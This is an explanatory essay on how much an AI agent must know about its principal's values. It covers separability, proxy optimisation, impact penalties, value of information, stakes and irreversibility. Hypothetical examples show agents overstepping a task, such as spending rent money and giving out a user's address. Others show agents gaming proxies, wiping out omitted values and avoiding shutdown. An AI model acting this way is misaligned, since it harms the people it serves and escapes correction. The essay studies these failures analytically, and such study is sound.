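Echenique (2014) proved in *Testing for separability is hard* that checking whether purchases fit separable preferences takes so much computation that no test can be practical on large data sets. Yet, as he points out, every empirical study of consumption assumes separability in some form, for instance by analysing supermarket purchases without the household's other decisions.

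Even when purchases pass a test, the result may mean little. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that the more goods there are, the easier it is for arbitrary behaviour to look like the result of consistent preferences. In one example, 82 per cent of all possible behaviour passes with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. Tests of separability that look for the same kind of consistency may have the same weakness.

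However, an agent doesn't need separability to hold exactly. If running had lowered Ana's ideal share of fresh food from 60 to 55 per cent, rather than to 40, her agent's mistake would have cost her the equivalent of about €2.60 out of €500. It would then be sensible for her to delegate the shopping, even if a large enough data set could show that her preferences are not separable.

A more serious problem is that people themselves overlook links between their choices. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to decode sequences of letters, and asked them how much extra pay they would need, at minimum, to do 30 sequences instead of 15. The average was $2.88 when the choice was described in terms of total work and pay, but $2.07 when the same choice was described as 15 extra sequences on top of 15 compulsory ones. The workers apparently paid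 too little attention to how tired they would already be.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann also prove that choosing narrowly and choosing broadly always lead to the same decisions only if the value of two things together is the sum of their separate values. So if Ana chooses in each area as if the others didn't exist, her agent could conclude that the areas are independent, when she has only failed to notice how they affect each other. Asking her helps only partly, because she may still not notice. If her agent had asked whether anything outside the kitchen affected what she wanted to eat, she might have sincerely said no, and thought of the running only when the pasta ran out in the second week of training.

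## Can a task that looks narrow still affect everything its principal cares about?

Even if Ana's preferences are separable, an agent's actions can affect parts of her life outside its task. Suppose her taste in food has nothing to do with the rest of her life. Her grocery agent could still spend the rent money on a bulk order of olive oil, fill the spare room with it, and give her address to forty shops in exchange for discounts. These actions would affect her finances, her home and her privacy, though she asked it only about food.

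A task's breadth depends on everything it affects, including things the instruction doesn't mention. Those effects depend partly on how capable the agent is. If Ana asks a weak agent to clear her late mother's house, it can list the furniture on a website and do little else. A more capable agent could also hire removal firms, bargain with her brother over the piano and persuade the neighbours to move their cars, and each of these affects something else she cares about. For a very capable agent, there may be hardly any narrow tasks, unless somebody can keep a task narrow without describing everything that lies outside it.

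### Tasks with an end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, hoped to do this by choosing goals that are limited in scope. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and alignment, defines a task as a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible within a limited region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task in this sense, because making one more paperclip would always achieve the goal more fully.

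Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* explains why such tasks might need less value knowledge than an open-ended mandate. The users can answer questions before and during the work, and the agent doesn't have to be as powerful as possible. Finding one safe way to do a particular job may also be simpler than identifying everything people value. But even an agent that only has to paint every car on Earth pink, the article's example, must not run over people standing in front of a car or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, and neither has anything to do with cars being pink.

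Setting limits on the goal is also harder than it looks. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The broomstick still has a reason to keep pouring after the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. If another bucket raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, it gains 0.0009 in expected value, and it loses nothing because its goal doesn't include keeping the floor dry.

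Arbital suggests letting the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. The broomstick can then fill the cauldron and stop, so it no longer has a reason to flood the workshop. But the rule still permits flooding, which also has at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. Yudkowsky thought a safe agent would also need other features, including a tendency to stop once it is doing well enough (mild optimisation) and a general reluctance to change things (low impact).

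### What a goal leaves out

The broomstick's goal leaves out the floor. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model such omissions in general. Their principal cares about L things and wants more of each, but the agent's simplified goal, or proxy, covers only J of them. All L things draw on the same limited resources, and the agent keeps improving the proxy as far as those resources allow.

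If the agent's changes settle into a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the agent raises the first two equally.

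| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises total value, because the site has too little revenue and more diversity than it needs. Total value peaks when all four attributes are equal. After that, the agent lowers total value by 5.9 to raise the proxy by 4.1, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

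In this example the four things are added together, so the designers' preferences are as separable as preferences can be. The damage comes through the shared resources, and a fixed budget for each area, like the one for Ana's groceries, would prevent it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Under two conditions, the agent eventually pushes the principal's total value below any level you name. The first is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted thing can become bad enough. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a reviewer fairly summarizes the result as saying that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some possible state is arbitrarily bad. The result doesn't apply to the table, where the omitted things can't fall below zero, so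 total value never falls below 14.1.

A limit of this kind can even leave the principal better off. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth considers two things of equal value, such as happiness and beauty, and an agent that maximises only happiness. Resources limit the amounts of happiness (x) and beauty (y) to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither amount can go below zero. The agent always ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Total value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

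Neth therefore proposes a different condition: at least one thing the proxy omits matters so much that losing all of it would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. When this condition holds, an agent that fully optimises the proxy does more harm than one that does nothing. You can often tell that it holds without knowing the exact trade-off weights. Ana, for example, may be quite sure that no salary she could earn would make up for having no friends.

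A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents a simple model in which even a small reward of this kind keeps the agent from the real goal. The agent keeps collecting the small reward because pursuing the goal would commit it to a long period without that reward. Similarly, if Ana wants the house empty so that she can sell it, an agent that gets credit for each item sold may go on selling teaspoons for months instead of handing over the keys.

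### Pressure and length

Whether all this eventually happens depends on how far the agent pushes the world towards the best state for the proxy, often called optimisation pressure, rather than on how long it works. A powerful agent might get from the top of the table to the bottom in an afternoon, while an agent that can change only a little could work for ten years and never leave the first row.

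Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two robots to show why capability matters. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. For highly capable agents, they prove a lower bound on how much information about the principal's values the goal must contain if the result is to be safe:

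information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest average probability, across the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about any one outcome it aimed at. D measures the gap between a safe result and the result of optimising a goal that contains no information about the principal. If the threshold for safety is 0.5 on their scale and the uninformed goal scores 0.01 (with an allowance for chance), D is about 2.3 bits. The goal must contain at least 23 bits if p is one in ten, but 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million. A smaller p requires more bits because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the goal has to rank many fallbacks correctly.

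The task's length does not appear in this formula, but it can matter indirectly. A longer course of events has more details, so an agent is less likely to be able to bring about any exact version of it.

The theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. An agent that knows Ana would hate to lose her mother's letters could then infer nothing about how much she values the photographs. Real preferences have much more structure, so the bound is probably far too high for them. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the bound stays high if a whole group is no easier to attain than one of its members. That condition seems doubtful for a group such as "Ana loses nothing of sentimental value", which an agent can bring about in thousands of ways.

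The paper's other main result is that a goal containing even a tiny amount of information about the principal's values can improve on a harmless default behaviour, as long as the agent stays close enough to that default and some harmless behaviours are better than others. So an agent may need to know much more about those values for the same task if it optimises harder. An agent that sells furniture through the usual auction houses can manage with much less knowledge of them than one that considers every possible way of raising money from a house.

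Limited pressure also gives the principal time to correct the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a principal who regularly replaces the proxy with one that covers whatever adds the most value for her per unit of resources at that point. In the first row of the table, a unit of resources adds seven times as much value when it goes to revenue as to diversity. By the third row, a unit adds the same value for all four things, and the agent should stop. If the agent wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough for her to keep up, every round leaves her better off.

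But as Neth points out, a principal who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. He discusses a less demanding rule of stopping when things start getting worse. Ana could follow that rule without knowing her own weights, but only if she notices the harm in time, and she might not miss the letters until long after the agent has sold the desk.

### Penalties for changing things

If an agent could leave everything outside its goal unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain. Nobody can list everything outside the goal, so researchers have tried penalizing the agent for change in general. According to Arbital, the hope is that "big impact" is simpler than "bad impact", which depends on values in complicated ways, and that an agent that avoids all big impacts will avoid the bad ones too.

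Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how much the agent's actions put out of reach. They subtract from its reward a multiple β of

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where s is the present state of the world and s′ is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all |S| possible states x, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, between 0 and 1. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, because it rules out more states.

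Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, has the agent maximise

R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In this formula, R is the reward for the task, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve the i-th of several auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. If it counted only decreases, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on increases its ability to achieve almost any goal.

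They tested it in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a crate stood in the way, and the quickest route to the goal pushed it permanently into a corner. An ordinary learning program took that route. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route that left the crate movable. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behavior, without anyone specifying that crates mattered. The full method passed all five of the paper's tests, and the ordinary program failed three.

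Both papers found that the penalty can backfire if it compares the world with the wrong baseline. An agent that compares it with the starting state may take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. An agent that compares it with a world in which it never acted may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both mistakes, but doing nothing still has to be harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, doing nothing in a car on a winding road means a crash, so the penalty would not count coffee spilled in the car.

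These methods seem to need almost no knowledge of the principal's values, but designers use some when they choose the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths (β from 0.1 to 300) in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best by the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. Turner and colleagues suggest the less demanding procedure of starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it until the agent does something useful. In their tests, an agent with a penalty strength λ above 1 never went to the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still lists the lack of a principled way to choose λ as one of the method's three main limitations.

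The bigger difficulty is deciding which changes count. Ana's mother's house might contain ten thousand objects, while a gridworld contains only a few, and its designers have already left out everything irrelevant. Burning a box of letters puts about as many states of the world out of reach as burning a box of old phone bills, so an agent that treats all states equally will keep both boxes or burn both. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. But an agent with those weights would already know something about its principal's values. Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power had a similar problem, because it depended on who drew up the list of goals.

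### Can "low impact" be neutral about values?

Some alignment researchers think that no measure of impact can work without knowledge of what people value. A very capable agent will foresee effects that people never think about. Suppose its work moves enough material to alter the planets' orbits slightly over a billion years. Measured by mass, that effect is far bigger than killing everyone on Earth, so an agent that measured impact this way might accept the deaths in order to correct the orbits. Chance meetings at a party can change which children are ever born, yet hardly anyone minds. On this view, an effect is large only in relation to what somebody values, so an agent must already know most of what people value to weigh its effects sensibly. It therefore makes no sense to build a safe agent first and teach it values afterwards.

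What people are indifferent to depends on what they can control. They leave the weather to chance because they can't change it. But if an agent could foresee that running a fan in Ana's kitchen would send a hurricane towards a city, running the fan would no longer be a small household matter.

Other researchers accept that a safe agent needs some knowledge of values but deny that it needs nearly all of it. They propose that the agent do what a well-motivated human delegate would do in its position. If two plans differ in a way Ana may care about, the agent explains the difference and asks her. If her answer would depend on how it asked, it finds out how she would like to be asked. If there is no time, it makes its best guess. They expect the remaining cases to be mostly rare or unimportant.

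Paul Christiano makes a related proposal in a comment on Arbital's article. An agent told to paint all the cars pink would treat the instruction as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn to avoid such plans. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would find out whether the agent had learned correctly until a mistake could be fatal.

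Using approval as a filter is also risky. If an agent searches very hard for the most profitable plan that Ana would not reject, it is likely to find one whose faults she can't see. Her approval is then another proxy, and the agent will sacrifice whatever that proxy leaves out. Human delegates are safer partly because they start with ordinary plans that other people have already tried.

The delegate also knows a lot before she starts. A professional house clearer who has never met Ana will set aside letters, photographs and medals and ring her about anything doubtful. On this reply, an agent must still know something about nearly every part of life its work could touch, including parts not mentioned in the instruction. But rough knowledge is enough for most of this, and much of what it needs to know is the same for everybody.

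Suppose clearing the house could affect forty things Ana cares about. Learning all forty weights would again take roughly 173 questions. But the agent needs only forty yes-or-no answers about whether she would mind to leave the right things alone. If it can already predict each answer with 95 per cent confidence, and the answers are independent, the remaining uncertainty is only about 11 or 12 bits. The agent could perhaps remove much of that with a few good questions, such as whether she wants to keep anything that looks worthless.

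Without those questions, it would be wrong about two of the forty on average. It would save the letters, as anyone would, but it might throw away a chipped ashtray that Ana remembers from her childhood.

Rough knowledge of the principal's values is enough only while the agent can leave things alone. If the house has to be empty by Friday and storage costs €200 a month, the agent can't keep everything that somebody might miss. It has to decide whether the ashtray, the piano and forty years of gardening magazines are each worth the space they take up, so it needs to know how much Ana would pay to keep each of them.

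## Do higher stakes need more knowledge, or more exact knowledge?

When deciding whether to sell the piano or the ashtray in Ana's mother's house, the agent faces the same question of whether Ana would rather have the object or the money. This is true even though the piano may be worth a hundred times as much, which makes it seem natural that the agent should know more about what Ana wants before selling it.

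### Ten times the value, the same choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o),

where U(o) is how much a person values the outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if she does A. If every U(o) becomes ten times as large, so does the expected utility of every act, and the best act is still the best. LessWrong's *utility function*, a short reference page, illustrates this with ice cream. All that affects someone's choices is how the step from vanilla to chocolate compares in size with the step from nothing to vanilla. Doubling the value of all three outcomes changes neither the comparison nor anything she does.

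Higher stakes therefore add no trade-offs by themselves. They make a mistake worse, so a question that might prevent one is worth more. How much it is worth is called the value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard helped to define in 1966 and the agent calculated for Ana's flats.

Suppose the agent can sell a small print from the house for €40. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana is fond of the print, which would make it worth €90 to her. Otherwise the print is worth €10 to her. Keeping it is worth €34 on average, so without asking, the agent sells. If the agent asked first, it would keep the print if she was fond of it, leaving her €50 better off than if it had sold. Asking is therefore worth 0.3 × 50, or €15, on average. The table compares the print with a painting for which every amount is ten times as large.

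| | Print | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | €40 | €400 |
| Worth to Ana if she is fond of it (30%) | €90 | €900 |
| Worth to Ana otherwise (70%) | €10 | €100 |
| Average worth of keeping it | €34 | €340 |
| Best choice without asking | Sell | Sell |
| Worth of asking | €15 | €150 |

Suppose the time and annoyance of a phone call are as bad for Ana as losing €20. The agent should then sell the print without ringing her, but ring about the painting. It should never ring about the print, because asking is worth at most €18.75 however unsure the agent is. It should ring about the painting unless it is at least 96 per cent sure that she would rather have the money, or at least 93 per cent sure that she would rather have the painting. For a picture worth ten times as much as the painting, those figures rise to 99.6 and 99.3 per cent.

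An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence ignores this difference. Dong and colleagues tested such agents on two guessing games. Naming the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15 earned 10. Each question deducted 0.01 points. An agent that calculated the value of information scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed level. The games differ in more than their stakes, and a diagnosis is a matter of fact, but the same reasoning applies to questions about values.

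Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method on household tasks with simulated users. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44 per cent. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. People may well increase the effort for important tasks, where questions are worth more, and these models would then ask fewer of them.

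### From stakes to precision

Suppose the agent is choosing a holiday for Ana. Five things matter to her, and the best holiday is worth €1,000 more to her than the worst. Call this difference S. If the errors in the agent's weights add up to ε, it can misjudge the difference between two holidays by at most S × ε, so it may pick one that is worth that much less to her than the best. To keep the loss below some amount L, it needs a precision of

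ε = L/S.

If Ana's answers are always right, the number of queries for a weighted sum grows as d log₂(1/ε), which is now d log₂(S/L).

| Things that matter (d) | Stakes (S) | Tolerated loss (L) | Precision (ε) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €1,000 | €10 | 0.01 | 33 |
| 5 | €10,000 | €10 | 0.001 | 50 |
| 10 | €1,000 | €10 | 0.01 | 66 |

As before, only the comparison between rows means much. Raising the stakes tenfold increases the number of queries by 50%, while doubling the breadth doubles it. The stakes would have to rise a hundredfold to have the same effect as doubling the breadth.

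As with the groceries, the agent needs the extra precision only if Ana tolerates no larger loss when more is at stake. If she would accept €100 on the €10,000 holiday, ε stays at 0.01. But there is a reason for L to stay the same. One more question about each of the d weights halves the error, which cuts the largest possible loss from Sε to Sε/2. If each question costs Ana c, the whole round costs dc. The agent should therefore stop when Sε/2 has fallen to dc, at which point the largest possible loss is 2dc. With five things at issue and questions that cost her €1 each, that is €10, whether the holiday is a cheap one or a very expensive one. (The average loss is smaller than the largest possible one, so a sensible agent would stop somewhat sooner.)

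### When answers are unreliable

Stakes matter so little here because each correct answer halves the range of possible weights. But people sometimes answer wrongly. If Ana gave the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the question, the agent could ask each question five times in different forms and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This would take five times as many queries, but raising the stakes tenfold would still increase the number of queries by only about half.

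However, Zilberstein and colleagues point out that people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value. An agent that narrows down the weights by halving their possible range asks about such pairs by design, and the two options get closer in value as it learns more.

Suppose the options differ in value by ε, and Ana picks the better one with probability ½ + kε, where k measures how sharply she judges. After T repetitions, the number of correct answers exceeds half by Tkε on average. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about √T/2. The agent can begin to tell which option she prefers only when Tkε is larger than √T/2, which means

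T > 1/(4k²ε²).

Ten times the precision now takes a hundred times as many repetitions. Ge and colleagues prove a bound that depends in the same way on the chance of a correct answer. They also extend an earlier result for a standard model of noisy choice, in which the error after n sufficiently varied comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The number of queries needed to reach error ε then grows as d/ε², or d(S/L)².

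The table shows how many times more queries the agent needs than when d is 5 and S/L is 100.

| How Ana's answers go wrong | Queries grow as | Ten times the stakes | Twice the breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | d log(S/L) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| One time in ten, on any question | d log(S/L), with a larger constant | About 1.5 times | About 2 times |
| More often when the options are closer | d(S/L)² | 100 times | 2 times |

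With realistic mistakes, stakes can matter far more than breadth. The problem is worse if Ana can't tell close options apart at all. Zilberstein and colleagues' analysis of noise allows any answer to be wrong when two outcomes differ by less than some margin. Different sets of weights can then fit the same answers, and the agent can't tell them apart however many queries it makes. If the margin is 2 per cent of the stakes, the agent can't guarantee a loss below €20 on a €1,000 decision, or below €200 on a €10,000 one.

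Repeating a question also helps only if Ana's mistakes are independent. She may remember what she said last time and say it again. If she wrongly believes that one of two operations leaves a large scar, she will make the same mistake every time, and taking her majority answer won't correct it.

Whether the hundredfold increase is realistic depends on how Ana's mistakes change with the amount at stake. Ge and colleagues measure value on a scale from 0 to 1 and keep the noise the same on that scale. This assumes that she misjudges a €10,000 decision by ten times as many euros as a €1,000 one. If she misjudged every decision by about the same number of euros, she would notice a €10 difference as easily in the larger decision as in the smaller one, and the number of queries would again grow only with the logarithm of the stakes.

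Most people are probably somewhere in between. They would notice an extra €50 on a dinner more readily than on a new kitchen, but they also think about the kitchen for longer. An agent can make use of that extra thought when a lot is at stake, because it may learn more from one question that Ana considers overnight than from dozens that she answers on the bus.

### What large losses bring in

A sum ten times as large is not always worth ten times as much. Suppose Ana has €60,000 in savings and a relative risk aversion (γ) of 3, as in the investment example. Someone offers her a bet with an even chance of winning one sum or losing a smaller one.

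| Win or lose | Average gain | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| €150 or €100 | €25 | €25 |
| €1,500 or €1,000 | €250 | €211 |
| €15,000 or €10,000 | €2,500 | −€1,165 |

Her agent should accept the two smaller gambles and refuse the largest. It can accept the smallest knowing almost nothing about her attitude to risk, because she would refuse it only if γ were close to 200. The largest is good for her only if γ is below 2, so the agent needs to know γ fairly well to decide on that one. This is consistent with the rule about multiplying every value by ten, because losing €10,000 is more than a hundred times as bad for her as losing €100. But a trade-off that the agent could ignore when the sums were small can matter when they are larger.

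Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, treat attitude to risk as something an agent must know in addition to what its user values. In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table there. Nate tries his luck, while Kate books the mediocre one. On this view, an agent needs to know about risk even to arrange a dinner. (Other theorists would say that Kate simply values certainty, and count it among her values.)

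What the agent learns from dinners may not hold for savings, though. In a 1980 study that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, Hans Binswanger offered gambles to farmers in India, some with prizes larger than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat averse to risk, and they became more so as the sums grew. Clatterbuck and colleagues also conclude that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. That is a serious problem when the stakes are high, because an agent has few actual choices to learn from, as with Ana, who has inherited €60,000 only once.

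An agent may not have to follow its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues take three views from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, on which the agent must defer to the user, must follow a fixed standard, or may adopt any reasonable attitude, including its own. Lara Buchak, for instance, has argued for the most cautious reasonable attitude when nobody knows what the person would want. Under such a rule, the agent could make a very risky decision without knowing Ana's γ, though she might not like the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is the most plausible view for an agent that represents someone, for example by writing her emails.

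Some other concerns count only past a threshold. Ana may want to always keep six months' rent in the bank, which is €7,200 if she pays €1,200 a month. Gambling €100 wouldn't touch this money, but gambling €55,000 would. Her brother won't mind if the agent sells a €40 print without offering it to him first, but he might not speak to Ana for a year if it does the same with a €4,000 painting. For the painting, the agent has to know how much she cares about staying on good terms with him.

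In these cases the agent needs to know about more of Ana's values because the larger sum makes the task broader. If her brother had no interest in pictures, the painting would raise only the question that the print does. Under the formula for exact answers, each new concern adds about seven queries when S/L is 100 and about ten when it is 1,000.

### Aligned enough for the job

Precise knowledge of someone's values is hard to get, and people often delegate without it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of financial advisers. Many people let an adviser invest their money despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill makes up for the difference in aims.

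They distinguish letting an agent make any decision at all from letting it make decisions of a certain kind. They prove that the broader permission makes sense only if the principal would come to share the agent's preferences between the options once she learned exactly what it believes and wants, which is a very demanding condition. The narrower permission requires only that the agent do better than she would, on average, over the decisions that are likely to come up.

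To compare the two, Herrmann and colleagues consider gambles that someone can accept or refuse, where refusing pays nothing. They give each way of deciding, D, an expected loss

L(D) = Σ P(ω) E_D(ω).

In this formula, ω is a possible state of the world and P(ω) is its probability according to the principal. E_D(ω) is her average loss in that state from D accepting losing gambles or refusing winning ones. She should delegate if the agent's expected loss is no higher than her own.

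In the first example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 2, so she always opens it, and her expected loss is about 1.67. Bob knows more, because he can look into another box and rule out one of the three values. But he values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he decided for her, her expected loss would be 1.75, so she should decide for herself.

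Multiplying the payoffs by ten shows what higher stakes do to this comparison.

| | Alice's expected loss | Bob's expected loss | Alice should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs and bias | 1.67 | 1.75 | Decide herself |
| Payoffs ten times as large, same bias | 16.7 | 13.3 | Delegate |
| Payoffs and bias ten times as large | 16.7 | 17.5 | Decide herself |

If Bob's bias stays the same size, the higher stakes are a reason to delegate, because the bias is now too small to change any of his decisions and his extra information is worth more. If the bias grows with the payoffs, the higher stakes don't change whether delegating is better.

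Both kinds of bias are common. An adviser who earns a fixed €50 for recommending one fund might let the fee sway him when €500 of Ana's money is at stake, but not when €50,000 is. If an agent gives sentimental value only two thirds of the weight Ana does, its bias grows with the stakes, because it undervalues a €90 print by up to €30 and a €900 painting by up to €300. Errors in trade-off weights generally grow in this way, so Ana can't count on higher stakes to make them unimportant.

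An agent may also face different decisions from its principal because it can do more, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. They account for reach by subtracting the expected gain from right decisions from the expected loss. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two good boxes that she can't. He scores −1.57 and she scores −0.11, where lower is better. Even an agent that tried to harm her could be worth having if its reach made its worst option better than her best. But reach can also raise the stakes, for instance by drawing her into large automated negotiations she would never have entered herself.

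To use any of this, Alice needs a fair idea of how biased Bob is, which she could get by trying him out. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models a principal who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and learns from the results, but it warns that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Ana can try a grocery agent for a month and lose very little, but she can't test an agent that way on a series of operations.

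Trial and error is a bad way to learn only when mistakes are both serious and irreversible. If an agent chose the wrong €10,000 kitchen and the shop took it back for a full refund, Ana and the agent would have learned something about each other at little cost.

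## Does an irreversible action need more knowledge, or the same knowledge sooner?

A full refund makes buying the wrong kitchen a minor mistake because the agent can learn what Ana wanted after it has acted. She says she can't stand the dark worktops, the shop takes the kitchen back, and the agent orders a lighter one. The purchase was in effect a query. The agent now knows what it would have learned by asking about worktops before paying, though it had the trouble of sending a kitchen back.

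Mistakes with groceries are easy to fix for the same reason, so groceries have a small recoverability parameter. An agent can begin such a task with rough knowledge of its principal's values and learn much of the rest from her corrections. But she has to notice a mistake in time. If the shop accepts returns for thirty days and Ana is abroad for six weeks, she can't return the purchase.

If the shop gave no refunds, the agent would still need to know only whether she likes dark worktops, but it would need to know before it paid. It could also delay paying, and economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile.

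### Selling the cabinet

Suppose a dealer offers €100 for an old cabinet in Ana's late mother's house. The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that keeping the cabinet would be worth €250 to Ana, and a 70 per cent chance that it would be worth nothing to her. The agent can't ask her yet, because she has said she can't face questions about her mother's things until next month. By then the dealer will pay only €95.

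| Choice | If Ana wants the cabinet (30%) | If she does not (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell it now | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| Keep it for good | €250 | €0 | €75 |
| Keep it for a month, then ask | €250 | €95 | €141.50 |

If the agent had to choose today between selling the cabinet and keeping it for good, it should sell. But if it waits a month, it can then do whichever Ana prefers, which is worth €41.50 more on average than selling now.

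Waiting is best even if the agent has only a poor guess about whether Ana wants the cabinet. If it can't ask her later, it should keep the cabinet only if the probability that she wants it is above 40 per cent. If it can ask her next month, it should wait whenever that probability is above about 3 per cent. An agent that estimates 10 per cent and one that estimates 90 per cent should therefore both wait. Both act well a month before they know the answer, and they need less exact knowledge now than they would for a final decision.

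When you expect to learn more, you have an extra reason to put off a step you can't take back. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed it for land development decisions. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. An agent that compared only the first two rows of the table would make the same mistake.

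The gain from learning in time is the option value. In the two-period model that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, it is

option value = E[max(keep, sell)] − max(E[keep], E[sell]),

where E is the expected value and both options are those available next month. For the cabinet, this is 141.50 − 95, or €46.50. It is what Ana's answer is worth, provided that the agent still has the cabinet when she gives it. Subtracting the €5 by which the dealer's price falls leaves the €41.50.

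The option value is never negative, because an agent that has heard the answer can still do what it would have done without the answer. If the agent would learn nothing, the option value is zero and waiting would lose €5.

The agent could also make the sale reversible. Suppose the dealer lets Ana buy the cabinet back within a month for €10 more than he paid. Selling today is then worth €100 if she doesn't want the cabinet and €240 if she does, or €142 on average, which is slightly better than waiting. If the markup is €50, the average falls to €130 and the agent should wait. If it is €150, Ana gains nothing by buying the cabinet back, so the sale is effectively final.

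*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that an action's reversibility also depends on how far its effects would fade by themselves. But whatever the dealer's terms, the agent needs the same knowledge of Ana's values, namely whether she wants the cabinet. The terms only determine whether it needs to know this before the sale or within a month after it.

### How long to wait

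An agent can also wait too long. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says a firm should invest only when deferring a project costs more than the information is expected to be worth. Suppose next month comes and Ana still can't decide. The price will drop another €5 over the following month, and the agent sees only a one-in-twenty chance that she will decide by then. Waiting once more and then making a final decision is worth about €92, so the agent should take the €95, even though it knows no more about her than it did at the start.

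The calculation also assumes that the answer comes with time, whatever the agent does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. But sometimes people find out what they want only by acting. Ana might have to live without the cabinet to discover whether she misses it. The agent could then lend it to her brother for a month, which would teach her much the same thing as selling it.

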